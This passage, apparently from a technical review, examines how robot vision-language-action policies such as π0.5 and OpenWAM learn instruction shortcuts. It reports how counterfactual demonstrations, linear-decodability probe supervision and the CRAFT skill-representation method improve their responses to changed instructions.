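If an instruction always goes with nearly the same movement, leaving out the scene hardly changes this average. A policy that looks up the movement by instruction can then reach almost the same loss as one that finds the object. This is a case of *underspecification*, where several solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

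Suppose the mug stands 10 cm left of centre in every demonstration, so the correct reach is −10. A policy that locates the mug in the scene and a policy that outputs −10 at the word "mug" both have an error of 0, and more demonstrations with the mug in the same place wouldn't change that. But if the mug stands at +10 in half the demonstrations, the best fixed output for "mug" is 0, with an average squared error of 100, while the policy that locates the mug still has an error of 0. A flow-matching policy could learn to reach left on some runs and right on others, but without using the scene it couldn't match the direction to the mug's position.

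The number of demonstrations matters less than the range of movements paired with each instruction. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. With four times the data, success after position swaps rose by at most about four percentage points in three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% in LIBERO-Object. They trained only one policy for each amount, so the fall may be partly chance, but more of the same data clearly didn't solve the problem.

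### The same instruction with a different movement

Chen and colleagues' remedy, *equivariant counterfactual training*, adds demonstrations in which a familiar instruction requires a different movement. They mirror and sometimes also shift a recorded scene, then transform the gripper's path in the same way. A controller replays the new path in the new scene, and they keep only the replays that complete the task.

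The method also has a training loss that puts each demonstration and its counterpart into the same update. It simply adds their two imitation losses,

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the changed scene and movement. To separate the effect of the data from that of the pairing, the researchers compared three versions of π0.5, each trained three times with the same number of steps and examples per step. The table shows success after position swaps.

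| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 36% |
| With counterfactual data | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 56% |
| With counterfactual data and pairing | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% | 59% |

The new data account for about 20 of the 23 points gained. Average success on new requests rose less, from 21% to 30% with the data alone and to 28% with both the data and pairing. This is unsurprising, because each pair changes the scene and keeps the instruction. Success on the ordinary tasks hardly changed.

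The policies had not simply memorised the test layouts. The researchers compared 500 swapped starting states per suite with the added training layouts, and even the closest match differed by an average of 6.4 cm per object.

On a real UR5e arm, one policy learned from 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and the others learned from 100 in each of four layouts. When the researchers moved the objects and the box to places that none of the policies had seen in training, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. Training on varied layouts raised this to 30, and adding pairing raised it to 35. Success in the original layout fell slightly, from 40 of 40 trials to 37.

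### A mirrored scene that looked too similar

In trial runs on LIBERO-Object, adding scenes mirrored front to back reduced π0.5's success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. Chen and colleagues explain that this mirroring changes the required reach but leaves the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image. The instruction no longer determines the movement, and the image doesn't clearly show which movement is right.

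Two other trial runs support this explanation. Mirroring left to right, which moves the landmarks across the image, kept ordinary success at 93%. Mirroring front to back and then shifting the scene gave 97%. But a policy that guessed between two otherwise sound movements should still succeed about half the time, so confusion over which way to reach may not fully explain the fall to 24%. The policy may also have blended the two movements into one that reached neither place.

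Making the scenes easy to tell apart was not enough to make the policy find moved objects. Success after swaps stayed at 12% or below in all of these trial runs. The large gain on LIBERO-Object appeared only in the main experiment, which trained on all four suites together and used a different fine-tuning method.

### Policies learned the distinctions in their data

Chen and colleagues also repeated their 381 changed-input tests with the trained policy. The share of runs that met the new requirement, or nearly did, rose from 27% to 48%, while the share showing familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the table, because fine-tuning updated all the weights of the original π0.5 but kept the trained policy's language model frozen.

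In LIBERO-Spatial, training changed how the policy responded to new destinations but not to new object names. When the instruction gave a new destination, the original policy still put the bowl in its usual place in 29 of 30 runs, and the trained policy did so in 3. When the instruction named a new object, both policies still picked up the bowl. The training data paired the same destination words with different locations, but every LIBERO-Spatial instruction named the same black bowl, so nothing in that suite required the policy to use the object's name, and it apparently didn't learn to.

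There is little evidence of what changed inside these policies. Swapping the instructions on recordings from the real arm redirected the planned movement about as often in a policy trained on one layout as in the policies trained on four. The measure therefore did not detect whatever made the four-layout policies so much better at finding moved objects.

### Training the network to mark the target

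Ji and colleagues measured both behaviour and internal activity in OpenWAM, and found that the counterfactual demonstrations that made the target easier to decode also improved the policy's behaviour. With the shorter version of this training, success in 16 held-out scenes rose from 11% to 48%. The training did not optimise the probe's score, so the higher score is good evidence that breaking the link between scene and command also changes the representation.

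They then asked whether improving the representation directly would improve behaviour. Their method, *linear-decodability supervision*, adds a linear classifier as a probe to each of three layers in OpenWAM's 30-layer network during training. The network receives a recorded image with an alternative instruction. Each classifier divides every image patch into 16 cells and predicts which cells show the requested object. Training also uses the classifiers' errors to adjust the network's weights.

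If a classifier gives a cell the score z, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a cell on the target and ln(1 + eᶻ) for any other cell. A score of 3 therefore costs about 0.05 on the target and 3.05 elsewhere. The researchers average these losses within each region and combine them as

L_probe = 0.50 L_target + 0.45 L_other object + 0.05 L_background.

The researchers average L_probe over the three layers and add a quarter of it to the policy's usual loss. Creating the alternative instructions requires only an outline of each object in the image, not a new demonstration. After 1,024 updates, they remove the classifiers, which therefore can't help the robot during the test.

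The table shows results on LIBERO-CF for three world-action models, including InternW0-Δ.

| Policy | Completed request, before | After | Completed usual task, before | After | Ordinary LIBERO tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 80.9% | 11.4% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 60.5% | 12.3% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 48.1% | 28.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

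LingBot-VA gained least, and the training seems to have damaged its ability to handle objects. On the placing tasks in RoboTwin-IF, the share of runs with a valid grasp fell from 95.2% to 64.4%. On the picking tasks, the gripper reached the requested object in 88.4% of runs, but the robot completed the task in only 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest that LingBot-VA is vulnerable to this damage because it uses some of the same weights for video and action, so a change meant for the image representation also alters the movement.

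### How the instruction signal grew

Ji and colleagues measured OpenWAM's instruction mark I and the instruction-independent difference U before and after this training. In layer 8, on 36 scenes whose layouts had no target labels in training, the average I grew from 3.4 to 14.1. Its direction changed little (the cosine similarity between the old and new averages was 0.90). The average U shrank slightly, from 26.1 to 22.9. The training therefore seems mainly to have strengthened a signal the network already had. This applies only to the earlier layers, because the direction of I changed more from layer 14 onwards, where the similarity was 0.38 to 0.70.

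The change is large enough to reverse the estimated preference. The researchers estimated the direction that the action depends on. U rose from −9.5 to −5.5 along that direction, and I rose from 2.8 to 12.8, where positive numbers favour the new object.

| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New object | −9.5 + 2.8 = −6.7 | −5.5 + 12.8 = 7.3 |
| Usual object | −9.5 − 2.8 = −12.3 | −5.5 − 12.8 = −18.3 |

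The sum used to favour the usual object under both requests, and now it favours whichever object the instruction names. These are averages, so the preference may not have reversed in every scene. OpenWAM completed the new request in only 13 of the 36 scenes, up from 2, but a robot that chooses the right object can still fail to pick it up.

A transplant gives more direct evidence that the new activity matters. The researchers ran the original network but replaced its layer-8 activity for the first image with activity from the trained network. This recovered 88% of the improvement in how far the first commands moved the gripper towards the requested object, and 98% on scenes that had labels in training. The original later layers could therefore already act on the stronger signal. However, the transplant copied all the activity at those image tokens, so it doesn't show that *I* alone was responsible.

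### Borrowing a movement from another demonstration

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) also change the instruction and keep the image, but they supply a movement without recording a new one. In their simulated task, a robot picks up one of four coloured cubes and puts it on one of four coloured plates. In the demonstrations, the cube always goes on the plate of the same colour, so once the blue cube is in the gripper, the image is enough to predict the blue plate. The other 12 cube-plate combinations have no demonstrations.

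Their method, CRAFT, gives the action expert two separate inputs. A *state representation* comes from the image alone, while a *skill representation* comes from the image and the instruction and should capture the current step, such as "place on the green plate". Suppose the image shows the blue cube in the gripper and the researchers change the instruction to ask for the green plate. Training then takes four steps:

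1. Compute the skill representation from this image and the changed instruction.
2. Find a demonstration of placing on the green plate, which in this dataset always involves the green cube.
3. Give the action expert the new skill representation together with the state representation from that demonstration.
4. Compare the output with the movement in that demonstration, and use the error to correct the skill representation.

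Training must therefore make the skill representation indicate the green plate even though the blue cube is in view. If the changed instruction affects only a later step, the current movement must stay the same.

On the 12 new combinations, π0.5's success rate rose from 8.4% with ordinary full fine-tuning to 84.2%, and GR00T N1.7's rose from 1.1% to 72.1%. On a real robot, π0.5 went from 9 to 43 successes in 60 trials. The table shows what each part of the training contributed. The "skill loss" trains skill representations from different demonstrations of the same step to be interchangeable.

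| Training with the two representations | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action loss only | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Skill loss added | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Skill loss and changes to later steps | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Skill loss and changes to the current step | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| All of these | 84.2% | 72.1% |

The large gain required instructions that conflicted with the image, covering changes to both current and later steps. Neither separate places for skill and state nor the skill loss made the network separate the two. The skill loss uses only the original demonstrations, where the colours always match.

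Chen and colleagues vary the scene under one instruction, which mainly makes the instruction shortcut fail. Ji and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, vary the instruction under one image, which makes the scene shortcut fail. The three papers use different benchmarks, so their success rates don't show which method works best.

### When the probe becomes part of training

After linear-decodability supervision, a high probe score is weaker evidence about how the policy works, because training optimised that score. Suppose a network adds one extra number to each image patch, 1 for the requested object and 0 elsewhere, but the action expert never uses it. A linear probe would score 100%, but the robot would still fetch the wrong object.

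The change in the robot's behaviour and the transplant result show that training did more to OpenWAM than teach it to encode a label it doesn't use. The probe can't show this, even on held-out images, because a network can learn to encode an unused label for new images too.

The same caution applies to one of Yang and colleagues' tests. They swapped skill representations between demonstrations and found that the planned movement changed by only 4% on average when both showed the same skill, and much more when they showed different ones. The skill loss trains the network to behave almost this way, so the result mainly confirms that the training achieved its aim. A similar loss, used without conflicting instructions, left π0.5 at 0.3% on new combinations.

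Behavioural tests are also less informative if training has covered the same cases. OpenWAM reached 65.1% after training with target labels from 46 of LIBERO-CF's 50 tasks. The policy had no demonstrations of those requests, but it had already learned which object each one referred to in that scene. Ji and colleagues therefore trained further versions without any labels from 7 of the 24 scenes.

| Policy | Labelled tasks, new starting positions | Scenes without labels |
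|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 66.9% | 49.6% |
| InternW0-Δ | 79.1% | 67.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 32.0% | 27.4% |

OpenWAM's 49.6% is the better estimate of how well the training carries over to new scenes. It is far above the original policy's 5.1% on the whole benchmark, although the mix of tasks differs. OpenWAM also fell back on the usual task more often in the unlabelled scenes, in 32.0% of runs compared with 4.8%. These scenes were not entirely new, because their ordinary demonstrations stayed in the training data and similar requests had labels in other scenes.

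Yang and colleagues' tests have a similar limitation. Their changed instructions describe the same combinations they later test, and for every method they report the checkpoint that did best in those tests. The absolute success rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, though choosing the best checkpoint is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8.4% and 84.2%. A stricter test would leave some combinations out of the changed instructions and choose the checkpoint using separate runs.

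Ji and colleagues' classifiers would also make poor monitors, because they learn to mark the object named in the instruction, whatever the robot does next.
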